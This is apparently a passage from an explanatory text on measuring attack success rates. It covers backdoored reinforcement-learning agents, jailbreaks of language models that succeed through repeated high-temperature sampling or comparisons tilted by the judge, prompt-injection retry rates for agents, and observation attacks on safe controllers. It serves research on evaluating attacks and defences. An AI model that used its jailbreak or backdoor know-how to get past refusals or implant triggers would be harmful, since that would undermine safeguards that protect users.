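An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which an attack works. Even when two attacks have the same access and budget, their success rates may not be comparable, because researchers disagree about which situations to use as trials and what the agent has to do for the attack to count as working.

### What each score counts

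The backdoor papers define success in at least five ways:

| Attack | Where the attacker shows the trigger in tests | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | In nearly every state, or in every state from a random point onwards | Target actions, compared with an unpoisoned agent; lost return; few steps until the agent loses a life |
| BadRL | In selected states where the target action does the most harm | Target actions in those states; lost return |
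| SleeperNets | In every observation of a normal episode | The probability of the target action |
| TrojanentRL, InfrectroRL | While the agent plays | The share of actions that match the target; lost return |
| Daze, continuous tasks | Across the task's states | The share of actions within 0.2 of the target |

For SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues record an episode without the trigger, add the trigger to every observation in it, and calculate how likely the agent is to choose the target action. The agent never acts on the altered observations, so the attack can't affect which situations it faces.

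Vyas and colleagues count target actions during episodes in which the trigger actually appears, so each action affects what the agent sees next. This can distort the count. Suppose a car takes the target action immediately in nine drives and crashes after one step, but never takes it during the 91 steps of a tenth drive. The attack works in 90% of drives, but only 9 of the 100 actions match the target.

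This difference may explain part of the gap between the two papers' scores for TrojDRL on Breakout, which were 99.8% and 26.9%. The size of the altered rewards doesn't explain the gap, because Rathbun and colleagues still measured 98.5% with rewards of +1 and −1, as in the original attack.

BadRL attacks an agent only in selected states. Cui and colleagues, who proposed it, argue that success rate alone can't measure an attack on a reinforcement-learning agent, because one wrong action can lead to a bad state and make the agent miss many later rewards. Their attacker aims to minimize the agent's return under attack.

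For continuous actions, the Daze paper defines the attacker's objective and the reported score differently. The objective is a small average distance from the target action, where the distance is the largest error in any motor. Rathbun and colleagues report the ASR as the share of actions whose distance is at most 0.2. An agent that always misses by 0.19 therefore scores 100%, while one that always misses by 0.21 scores 0%. The average distance would show whether SleeperNets' 0% on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, was a near miss or a complete failure.

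The same threshold is also harder to meet for robots with more motors. Half Cheetah has six, Hopper three and Reacher two. If an attack got each motor within 0.2 of its target 90% of the time, independently of the others, its success rate would be 53% on Half Cheetah, 73% on Hopper and 81% on Reacher.

Lost return can rank attacks differently from success rate. Vyas and colleagues measure it as the attack effectiveness rate, which is the average drop in return when the trigger appears. On Space Invaders, TrojDRL and InfrectroRL lowered the return by almost the same amount, 72.6% and 73.4%, but their success rates were 26.8% and 100%. On Beam Rider, all four attacks had a success rate of 100%, yet the drop in return ranged from 75.6% to 93.5%. If the four agents had all taken the same action at every step, they should have played about equally badly. The attacks may therefore have had different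 target actions or shown the trigger at different times, or the agents' normal returns may have differed.

### Two cars with opposite scores

Suppose two backdoored cars each make ten decisions on the motorway with the trigger in view. The target action is to accelerate, which is dangerous only at the sixth decision, when another car is merging.

Car A accelerates at every decision except the sixth. It is already close to its top speed, so accelerating does not change its reward. Car B accelerates only at the sixth decision and hits the merging car. With the rewards from the earlier motorway example and γ = 0.9, an uneventful drive has a return of 1.95, and this crash reduces it to 0.64.

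| Measure | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Target action in all triggered observations | 90% | 10% |
| Target action in the dangerous state | 0% | 100% |
| Drives with at least one target action | 100% | 100% |
| Lost return | 0% | 67% |
| Decisions until failure | No failure | 6 |

An attacker who wants a crash would prefer Car B, while one who wants the car to accelerate on command would prefer Car A, even though Car A fails to accelerate at the one moment when doing so would cause harm. Both the 90% and the 10% are correct, but a paper that reported only one of them would give readers a poor idea of what the attack can do.

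### Correcting for an unpoisoned agent's choices

An unpoisoned car also accelerates, so some of Car A's 90% may not be due to the backdoor. If an unpoisoned car would accelerate at eight of the ten decisions, the attack adds only 10 percentage points. The trigger would then have changed one of the two decisions at which the unpoisoned car would have done something else.

If p is the poisoned agent's rate and b is the unpoisoned agent's rate, researchers can report p − b, or the share of the remaining decisions that the attack changed:

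(p − b) / (1 − b) = (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 50%

This formula assumes that the trigger never makes the agent avoid the target action. Car B breaks that assumption because it accelerates less often with the trigger in view than it normally would. Its corrected score is negative, even though the trigger makes it crash.

In 2019, Kiourti and colleagues compared how often their backdoored agents and a normally trained agent took the target action. They also required the trigger to have little effect on the normal agent's performance, so that they wouldn't mistake an existing weakness for a backdoor. Researchers should therefore measure b by showing the trigger to an unpoisoned agent, in the same observations that they use for the poisoned one. Also measuring b without the trigger would show whether the trigger itself confuses agents.

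The later papers' headline success rates don't include this correction, which matters most for low and middling scores. Breakout has four actions, so an agent that chose at random would take the target action 25% of the time. TrojDRL's success rate in the experiments by Vyas and colleagues was barely higher, at 26.9%. If an unpoisoned agent's rate were also 25%, the corrected score would be 2.5%. The trigger did have some effect, reducing the agent's return by 53%, but the success rate is weak evidence that the agent had learned the target action. The same correction would lower the 99.8% in the SleeperNets paper only to 99.7%.

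Car Racing raises the same doubt. Its standard discrete version has five actions, and several weak results in the SleeperNets paper are close to one in five, including 18.1% for one setting of TrojDRL-W and 22.3% for a version of SleeperNets. These attacks may not have implanted a backdoor. On Highway Merge, by contrast, BadRL-M poisoned very little and its agents took the target action only 0.2% of the time, so an unpoisoned agent probably takes it very rarely. A success rate of 20% would be clear evidence of a backdoor there.

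### Success and stealth

Rathbun and colleagues treat a backdoor's success and its stealth as two objectives. Success is the average probability that the agent takes the target action in triggered states. The backdoor is stealthy if, in the original task, the average absolute difference in value between the poisoned policy and an unpoisoned one is small.

In practice, Rathbun and colleagues measure stealth with the benign return ratio (BRR), which is the poisoned agent's return divided by an unpoisoned agent's. Vyas and colleagues call a similar measure clean data accuracy, although it is based on returns and not the share of correct answers. Rathbun and colleagues use returns during training, because the victim sees them, while Vyas and colleagues test agents after training. Using returns during training can slightly favour SleeperNets over TrojDRL, because TrojDRL's agents act on the trigger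 while they train, which can reduce their real reward, and SleeperNets' agents never do.

The Car Racing results show why neither score is enough alone. Each attack ran with two sizes of altered reward, c:

| Attack | c | ASR | BRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL-W | 5 | 18.1% | 96.2% |
| TrojDRL-W | 10 | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| BadRL-M | 5 | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| BadRL-M | 10 | 23.0% | 100% |
| SleeperNets, α = 1 | 10 | 100% | 97.0% |

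The main comparison in the SleeperNets paper uses c = 10 for TrojDRL-W and c = 5 for BadRL-M, the settings with the higher success rates. At these settings, TrojDRL-W beats BadRL-M by 73.0% to 44.1%. But the racing agent attacked by TrojDRL-W at c = 10 loses nearly three quarters of its normal return, and few victims would deploy it. If the victim requires a BRR of at least 90%, TrojDRL-W has to use c = 5 and loses to BadRL-M by 18.1% to 44.1%, while SleeperNets beats both attacks with or without this requirement.

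The selection also makes TrojDRL-W look less stealthy than it can be. The agent kept 96.2% of its return in the other setting, but a reader who sees only the chosen one might conclude that the attack always ruins the agent's performance.

One fair solution, as with poisoning rates, is to fix a minimum BRR in advance and take each attack's best success rate above it. Another is to plot both scores for every setting and draw the frontier, which consists of the settings that no other setting of the same attack beats on one score without losing on the other. A sweep of c for TrojDRL-W on Highway Merge, with the poisoning rate capped at 0.5%, gives enough points to do this:

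| c | ASR | BRR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3% | 98.2% |
| 20 | 11.4% | 94.7% |
| 30 | 30.6% | 95.1% |
| 40 | 57.2% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 56.7% | 90.8% |

Only c = 20 is off the frontier, because c = 30 is better on both scores. Raising the minimum BRR from 90% to 91% would cut the attack's score from 57.2% to 30.6%, and measurement error alone could determine which of the two scores the attack gets. For the same attack at c = 40, Rathbun and colleagues list BRRs of 91.4%, 90.4% and 88.7% in three tables, each time with the same success rate.

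The frontier makes the comparison with SleeperNets much more reliable. At c = 20 and without cancelling future rewards, SleeperNets had a success rate of 98.9% and a BRR of 99.4%. Both scores are higher than those of any TrojDRL-W setting in the table, so SleeperNets ranks higher whatever minimum is chosen.

Averages can still hide whether the same agent achieves both goals. Suppose an attack produces one agent that always obeys the trigger but can't drive, and another that drives perfectly but ignores the trigger. Success and return both average 50%, although neither agent is useful to the attacker. On Car Racing, the published average and standard deviation for TrojDRL-W at c = 10 imply that the attack succeeded almost always with two seeds and only about 19% of the time with the third. Researchers could report the share of training runs that meet a minimum on both scores alongside the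 averages.

### What a capped return ratio hides

The SleeperNets paper caps the BRR at 100%. The cap makes sense if the victim worries only about poor performance, but it hides above-normal results, which count as deviations under the paper's own definition of stealth. The Daze paper reports uncapped returns. Agents poisoned with Daze averaged 479.8 on Frogger, compared with 380.4 for unpoisoned agents, a ratio of 126%. The ratio was 111% on Hopper and 104% on Q*bert. With a cap, all three would appear as 100%.

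Such high ratios may mean that the attack improved training. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Daze's random actions work like a known technique for making agents more robust. The ratios may also be high because the unpoisoned agents happened to train badly, in which case every attack on that task looks stealthier than it is. Reporting the ratio without a cap at least lets readers notice the problem.

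The result also depends on whether ratios are capped at 100% before or after averaging. If three agents have ratios of 60%, 100% and 140%, their average is 100%. Capping each ratio first gives 60%, 100% and 100%, for an average of 87%.

Ratios also fail when returns are negative. Unpoisoned agents on Reacher averaged −5.4, while agents poisoned by TrojDRL averaged −15.8, which is much worse. Dividing −15.8 by −5.4 gives 293%, and capping that figure would give the attack a perfect stealth score. Rathbun and colleagues avoid this by reporting the returns themselves. Researchers who want a percentage can use an agent that acts at random as the zero point:

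(poisoned return − random return) / (unpoisoned return − random return)

This is 100% for normal performance and 0% for performance no better than random, whatever the sign of the returns.

### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out general conditions for comparing success rates. Its main examples are jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a language model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse.

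Chouldechova and colleagues begin with two hypothetical jailbreaks that succeed in 65% and 40% of tests. These figures describe only the requests tested. To say that the first jailbreak is better, researchers have to generalise to requests they didn't test and assume that this kind of success is what makes a jailbreak good. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the 65% were for two-year survival instead, the comparison would be meaningless however many patients took part.

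An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds. This probability, called the estimand, depends on the precise definition of success, the distribution of goals that attackers might have, and the conditions under which they work. Chouldechova and colleagues call these three things together a probabilistic threat model. The estimand also depends on how researchers combine several attempts into one result. In jailbreak research, the goal is usually a harmful request, and the success rate is the share of requests that the attacker got the model to fulfil, not the share of attempts that worked.

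Two attack success rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its probability accurately (measurement validity). Confidence intervals don't show whether either condition is met, because they only account for chance variation in the sample.

For backdoor attacks on agents that choose from a list of actions, it is easy to check whether the agent took the target action, so deciding what counts as a success is rarely the main problem. Two success rates often can't be compared because one is averaged over normal episodes and the other over triggered episodes or the most dangerous states.

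Chouldechova and colleagues present the two conditions together as sufficient, which leaves room for some unequal comparisons. These can still support a claim if every inequality favours the method that scores lower. Suppose method A succeeds more often in one attempt than method B does in fifty. Giving A another 49 attempts can't lower its score, so A would also score higher with fifty attempts each.

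### How repeated attempts raise a score

In the main jailbreak example, the unevenness favours the attack with the higher success rate. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their own method, Generation Exploitation, with an earlier one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG on Meta's language model Llama 2 13B Chat.

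Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two methods had very different numbers of chances to succeed. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request, but the model then gave only one response for the judge to assess. Generation Exploitation drew 8 responses from each of 49 settings, 392 in total. A scoring program picked the most promising one, and the attack succeeded if a separate judge accepted it. This is close to testing whether at least one of the 392 responses worked.

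A method that fails on almost every attempt can still have a nearly perfect score if it gets many attempts and only one has to succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 1%, this is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging GCG on 392 of the strings it produced during its 500 steps. This would equalise the number of responses, but not the computation or access. GCG needs the model's gradients, while Generation Exploitation only needs control over the settings. A complete comparison would also report how much computation and what access each attack requires.

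To test whether the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests and drew 49 responses from each of the 49 settings. A single response succeeded around 20% of the time under almost all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

Two settings can have the same success rate for one attempt but very different rates over many attempts, because the average doesn't show how success varies between requests. Suppose that under one setting, a model always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest. The success rate is 20% for one attempt and still 20% for 49. Under another setting, every request has a 20% chance at each attempt. The rate for one attempt is again 20%, but over 49 attempts nearly every request succeeds at least once. Settings with more randomness raised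 many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is enough when the attacker can keep trying.

A simple baseline is to send the original request repeatedly, without any jailbreak. A large 2024 evaluation by Junjie Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but gave the baseline only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline's success rate was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation had reached 88%, and most were below 60%.

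They used a different judge from the original study, so they don't claim that repetition matches the best jailbreak exactly. Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, about 39% of requests would have at least one false success in 50 harmless responses. Some of the 83% could come from such errors. Still, a jailbreak tested with 50 attempts should have to beat 50 attempts without a jailbreak.

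Two scores with the same label may combine attempts differently. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the success rate when an attacker may try several prompt templates on each request and keep whichever works. Others use it for the success rate of the single template that works best across all requests. If one template works on half of the requests and a second works on the other half, the score is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second. Having more templates or settings to choose from also generally raises the score.

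### Flawed requests and judges

A coherent comparison can still fail if the measurements are poor, for example because a test set doesn't match its description. Chu and colleagues intended each of their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of major providers, but one request only asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

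They also warn against comparing success rates between categories of harm, because nobody has made the requests in each category equally difficult. The same applies to backdoor attacks on different games, because the target action may be harmless in one game and fatal in another.

Another cause is the judge, which is often a language model itself. Let α be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. For single attempts, the expected score is

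ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The same judge can make equal attack success rates look different, even if its overall accuracy is the same on both models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models both truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second, the expected scores are 46% and 60%.

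If researchers know both rates, they can recover the true probability:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both models. The correction for an unpoisoned agent has the same form, with the unpoisoned rate in place of the FPR and a TPR of 1. Both corrections remove the successes that would have appeared without a successful attack.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) in which a jailbreak's success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. A judge's errors can also depend on the jailbreak. For example, strings of nonsense characters may produce confused responses that the judge misclassifies as compliance.

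Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge separately for each model and each jailbreak. They also ask researchers to define what they are measuring, choose probabilities that can support the intended claim, and check that complying with each test request would be harmful. None of this is necessary if the aim is only to show that a failure is possible, because one genuine example is enough.

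### Success rates for language-model agents

Language-model agents, which can take actions such as running code or opening web pages, also face attackers who can try again. Press reports on the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document that Anthropic published with this 2025 model, give success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The last column shows what would happen if every attempt had the same independent chance of success:

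| Attempts | Reported success rate | With an independent 4.7% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The reported success rate after 100 attempts is far below the prediction, probably because some targets were much harder to attack than others and repeated attempts helped little against them. If attempts on each target are independent and equally likely to succeed, differences between targets can only lower the overall rate below the prediction. A success rate of 4.7% for one attempt could then lead to anything from 4.7% to 99.2% after 100. An attacker who learns from failures could exceed even 99.2%.

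A single-attempt rate can therefore rank two agents wrongly for an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose one agent has a 4.7% chance of failing at every attempt on every task, while another always fails on 10% of tasks and never on the rest. After one attempt, the first agent looks safer, with a rate of 4.7% against the second's 10%. After 100 attempts, the first agent's rate is 99.2% and the second's is still 10%.

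The right number of attempts depends on how soon someone would notice and stop the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure exposes the attacker with probability d, the chance of succeeding before exposure is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 4.7% and each failure exposes the attacker with probability d = 10%, an attacker who retries until success or exposure succeeds about 33% of the time. If every failure exposes the attacker, this falls to 4.7%, and the single-attempt rate is the right one to compare.

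## How should attacks on already trained agents be compared?

The effort required to attack an already trained agent can be measured by the size of each false observation, the number of steps attacked, the number of times the attacker runs the victim's policy and, for newer methods, the amount of training the attacker needs. Poisoning rate does not apply, since the attack happens after the agent's training. Papers that match attacks on the size of false observations can still compare attacks that differ widely on the other measures.

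### From single gradients to trained attackers

The earliest attacks borrowed a method from image recognition. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents on four Atari games, then altered every image the agents saw with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient of the policy network per image. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's return by half or more. Storing the image in the usual 8-bit format would round away a change that small.

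They also attacked policies whose weights the attacker couldn't see, by calculating the changes on a substitute policy for the same game. These attacks did less damage, and the least when the substitute was trained with a different learning algorithm, but they still hurt the agent's performance in most games.

Attacking at every step wastes effort, because a wrong move in Pong does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) proposed attacking only when the probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions differ by at least a threshold. In five Atari games, this reduced the reward as much as attacking at every step did, with a quarter as many attacks.

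The attack alters fewer observations but needs just as much access, because the attacker still has to run the victim's policy at every step to calculate the difference, including the three quarters of steps that it leaves unaltered. The kind of change also differs, since Huang and colleagues push the agent away from its preferred action, while Lin and colleagues search for a change that makes it take its least preferred one. A fair test of timing has to use the same kind of change for both attacks.

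The threshold means little outside one experiment. For agents that estimate action values, Lin and colleagues convert the values into probabilities using a formula with a temperature setting. Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 2 and 1. Their probabilities differ by 0.46 at a temperature of 1 and by almost 1 at a temperature of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would attack in this state only at the lower temperature. Researchers should therefore report the share of steps attacked.

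*Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) describes most earlier work, including the timed attack, as assuming that the attacker has full access to the policy and can change the whole observation. It instead limits what the attacker knows, which part of the observation it can change, and at which steps it can attack. A comparison needs to state all three limits, because an attack can be tightly restricted in one respect and much less so in another.

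All of these attackers choose a change for its effect on the agent's next action. But the most harmful change may leave the agent's reward unchanged at first and lead to a crash five steps later. SA-RL, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, finds such changes by training the attacker with reinforcement learning. The attacker sees the true observation, chooses a change within ε, and gets more reward when the victim gets less. It doesn't need the victim's weights, but it has to train against the victim for a long time. In PA-AD, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, a learned component decides which way to push the victim's action, and a gradient calculation finds the change to the observation that does it. This makes the learning task simpler, but the attacker again needs the victim's gradients.

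These methods are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they require training. A ten-step gradient attack needs no training but runs the victim about ten extra times at each attacked step. An SA-RL attacker that trains for 2 million steps runs the victim 2 million times beforehand, then needs no extra runs. The two totals become equal after about 200,000 attacked steps, or 200 episodes of 1,000 steps. The training should count for an attacker with a single chance at a short episode, but it hardly matters for one who plans to attack thousands of copies of the same controller.

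### A price for each attack

Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, combine timing with learning. Their attacker tries to make a simulated car crash while it turns left at a junction or merges from a motorway ramp. It may attack at most 4 or 7 times in some of the tests, in episodes of up to 30 steps. They score attacks partly by an efficiency measure:

collision rate × e^(−0.05 × average number of attacks)

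The choice of 0.05 as the coefficient can decide which attack scores higher. Suppose one attack method causes a crash in 80% of drives using seven attacks per drive, and another causes a crash in 60% using two. The first scores 0.56 and the second 0.54. With a coefficient of 0.1, the first would score 0.40 and the second 0.49. Reporting the collision rate and the number of attacks separately, as Fan, Lei and Chang also do, lets readers choose their own coefficient.

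The formula leaves out how much training the attacker needs. Each attacker trained for 512,000 steps, about 37 times the 14,000 steps used to train the drivers it attacked. It also learned from an "expert" policy built on 250,000 samples recorded from earlier trained attackers, whose own training isn't included in the 512,000 steps.

The recordings also matter when choosing a baseline. In the tests with the tightest limits, the new method improved the collision rate by over 10% on average compared with an attacker that learned without the expert. Two simpler ways of using the same expert improved it by 7.24% and 6.56%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the expert's data, and the new way of using it added a few points.

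A larger ε didn't always cause more crashes. On the merging task, with up to seven attacks, the expert policy caused crashes in 53% of drives at ε = 0.05 and 46% at ε = 0.1. With up to four attacks, the same increase in ε lowered the rate from 16% to 8%. As with poisoning budgets, an attacker allowed an ε of up to 0.1 should be scored on its best result at any ε within that limit.

### Why equal ε is not equal effort

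An ε has no meaning without its norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Huang and colleagues tested three. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, the ℓ2 norm is the overall length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. To put the three on a common scale, they set the limit under each norm to the size of a change that moves every number by ε.

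Their agents received four images of 84 × 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 numbers. With ε = 0.001, the limits were as follows:

| Norm | Limit | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 for each number | Change every pixel imperceptibly |
| ℓ2 | 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.168 | Spread the change unevenly, with larger changes where they matter most |
| ℓ1 | 0.001 × 28,224 = 28.2 | Turn about 28 black pixels white |

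Of these limits, ℓ∞ is the strictest and ℓ1 the loosest. Every change that the ℓ∞ limit allows also satisfies the ℓ2 limit, and every change that the ℓ2 limit allows satisfies the ℓ1 limit. At the same ε, the best possible ℓ1 attack is therefore at least as strong as the best ℓ∞ attack. Huang and colleagues found the ℓ1 attacks the most damaging, as this ordering would suggest. In one Pong example, an ℓ1 attack drew a false ball below the real one. Someone looking at the screen might notice that, but could not see the ℓ∞ change.

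The effect of a given ε also depends on the units of the observation. If the motorway car receives its speed in metres per second, an ε of 0.05 shifts the reading by 5 centimetres per second. If the software divides speeds by 40 before passing them on, the same ε shifts the reading by 2 metres per second.

Even when the norm, units and victim are fixed, ε only limits the size of a change and doesn't measure how well the attacker chooses it. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track by changing the encoded camera image and motion readings that its policy received. With random changes at ε = 0.1, the robot's safety cost was 8.0%, slightly below the 9.0% it had without an attack. With changes calculated from the victim policy's own gradients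 at the same ε, the safety cost was over 80%.

### What each attacker knew about the safe controllers

The robot test was part of a larger study of controllers trained to earn rewards while staying within a safety limit. The attacker tried to raise the safety cost, which in most of the simulated tasks is the number of steps on which the agent leaves a permitted area or drives too fast.

Fan and colleagues assume an attacker who has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and can practise in a matching environment, but can't query the victim or see inside it. The attacker learns three models: one scores how far a situation departs from the safe recordings, one imitates a controller, and one predicts what happens next. At each step, the attacker searches for a small change to the observation that would move the imitation controller towards a situation with a worse score, then shows the altered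 observation to the real controller. The attack also works on the real controller if it reacts as the imitation does.

The rival attacks had different information:

| Attack | From the victim | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Largest change in action (two "MAD" attacks) | The policy's gradients | Nothing |
| Max-cost and Max-reward | The policy's gradients, and the critics that estimate its future cost and reward | Nothing |
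| Demonstration-guided | No gradients, critics or queries | 20 recorded episodes, and 12,000 steps of practice in the task |

Fan and colleagues compared the attacks on five simulated tasks, using three values of ε for each task. The new attack caused a higher safety cost than every random attack in 12 of the 15 combinations, and in 7 it also beat both attacks that used the critics.

They describe the random attacks as having the same access. A random attacker does have the same access to the victim, but it has neither the recordings nor the practice. Beating it in 12 combinations therefore shows that this information is useful to an attacker, but not that the method uses it well.

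In a more demanding test, Fan and colleagues let the rival attacks use the recordings too. They replaced the learned safety score with each of three simple measures of how unusual a situation was compared with the recordings, and kept the rest of the attack. The learned score beat the best of the three in 9 of 12 combinations. On the CarCircle task at ε = 0.1, it raised the cost to 96.8, against 62.6 for the best simple measure. This is better evidence for the method, and it also shows that an attacker could do much of the damage with less work.

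The 7 wins over critic-based attacks support the claim that weaker attackers can do as well as stronger ones, but only for some tasks and budgets. They don't show that knowing the critics is useless. An attacker who knows the critics can ignore them and run another attack. On the robot, the critic was almost flat within the permitted range, so following its gradient mainly made the robot slow down.

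The robot test also comes close to the crossed design that would settle many disputes about backdoor attacks, because it ran two methods under two kinds of access. The table gives the average safety cost at ε = 0.1:

| Method | Gradients from the attacker's imitation controller | Gradients from the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in action | 34.7% (10 runs) | 83.9% (5 runs) |
| Demonstration-guided | 65.2% (19 runs) | 81.9% (5 runs) |

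With access to the victim's gradients, the two methods perform about equally well. Without it, the older method loses 49 points and the new one only 17, so the improvement is specific to attackers who lack that access. If only the old attack had been given access, the new one would have looked 19 points worse. If only the new attack had been given access, it would have looked 47 points better. The samples are small, and Fan and colleagues pooled runs from four sessions, but the pattern is easy to interpret because ε and the victim stayed the same.

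The recordings can come from a different controller for the same task. When Fan and colleagues used such recordings, the typical attack caused about as much cost as before (median ratio 1.03). A threat model with "no access to the victim" may therefore cover many more attackers than it seems to, since anyone who had recordings of some safe controller and could practise the task would qualify.

### Attacks that end the episode early

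Total cost over an episode can make a more severe attack look milder. It equals the violations per step multiplied by the number of steps, and an attack that crashes the agent reduces the number of steps.

In DroneCircle, a simulated drone flies in circles and has to stay within a boundary. As the disturbance ε rose from 0.01 to 0.20, violations per step under the new attack rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The total cost rose to 54.8 at ε = 0.05 but fell to 43.2 at ε = 0.1. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that the drone coped better with the larger disturbance.

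Fan and colleagues explain the effect and report the rate per step alongside the total. However, their main comparison for DroneCircle uses only ε values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the range in which the total cost rises with ε. The count of 12 out of 15 leaves out the larger budgets, where the total is misleading. A count based on violations per step could have included them.

For the robot, they instead counted as violations all the steps that remained in the 300-step run when it left the track. An early crash then always raises the violation count, but the count largely measures crashing. Under the new attack, the median run lasted 93 steps, so the undriven steps alone made 69% of a typical run count as violations. They also report the share of runs that ended off the track, which keeps the two kinds of harm separate. The new attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, and random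 changes did so in none of 5.

Lost return would have been an even worse measure, because the agents broke the safety rules while still doing the task. On DroneRun, a straight-line version of the task, raising ε increased the average return under attack from 829 to 964, while the safety cost rose from 8.7 to 256. On a driving task, the return barely changed as the safety cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9. A comparison based on return would therefore have ranked some of the most dangerous attacks last.

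### The worst of several learned attackers

When researchers test an agent they have trained to be robust, a high return under attack may mean that the agent is robust or that the attacker was weak. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) therefore score each agent on its lowest return across three learned attacks (SA-RL, PA-AD and Robust SARSA). Robust SARSA learns to estimate how good each of the victim's actions is, then steers the victim towards bad ones.

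They tested eight training methods on three simulated walking and running tasks, which gives 24 agents. According to their published results, Robust SARSA produced the lowest return for 13 agents, SA-RL for 8 and PA-AD for 3. No single attack would have been enough. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the choice of attack even changes which agent looks best:

| Agent's training method | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
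|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA | 4,858 | 3,866 | 4,339 | 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 | 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,444 | 4,470 | 4,466 | 4,444 |

RaC-SA is narrowly the best of the three under Robust SARSA and clearly the worst once SA-RL joins the test.

Learned attackers also depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate. Andam and colleagues therefore trained 2,328 attackers against each agent. They say earlier work had used numbers such as 30, 50 or 216. They write that each attacker had different settings, but the lists in their appendix give 776 combinations, each apparently run with three seeds. That is still a very wide search. If only 1% of settings produce a strong attacker, someone who tries 30 settings at random will miss all of them 74% of the time. The chance falls to 11% with 216 settings and below 0.1% with 776.

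The search used about 4.2 billion steps of attacker training per agent, some 2,000 times the agent's own training. Each SA-RL and PA-AD attacker trained for 2 million steps, as long as the agent itself, while the Robust SARSA runs were shorter. The search took 1,382 processor hours per agent and over 33,000 for all 24 agents.

These results don't support a ranking of the three attacks, because PA-AD had 1,296 attackers, SA-RL 600 and Robust SARSA 432. An attack with more attempts is more likely to find a strong attacker by chance. PA-AD used 68% of the processor time but was the strongest attack on only 3 agents, which suggests that it was inefficient here. A fair comparison would give each attack the same number of processor hours and plot the lowest return found so far against the hours used.

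The way agents were selected also weakens the results. Andam and colleagues first picked agents that performed well without an attack, then discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust SARSA attackers. They ran the full set of attacks on the remaining agents and reported the agent that did best. The published score is the highest of several noisy scores, so it probably overstates that agent's robustness somewhat. Training a fresh set of attackers against the chosen agent, and reporting only their results, would remove this bias.

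Their way of averaging may also hide failures. They report the interquartile mean of the returns, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values, even though the lowest quarter matters most for an agent that has to be safe. If they applied it to single episodes, as their description suggests, an attack that makes a robot fall in 20% of episodes might not change the score at all. If the return were 0 in those episodes and 5,000 in the rest, the ordinary mean would be 4,000 but the interquartile mean would be 5,000.

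### What a standard benchmark leaves out

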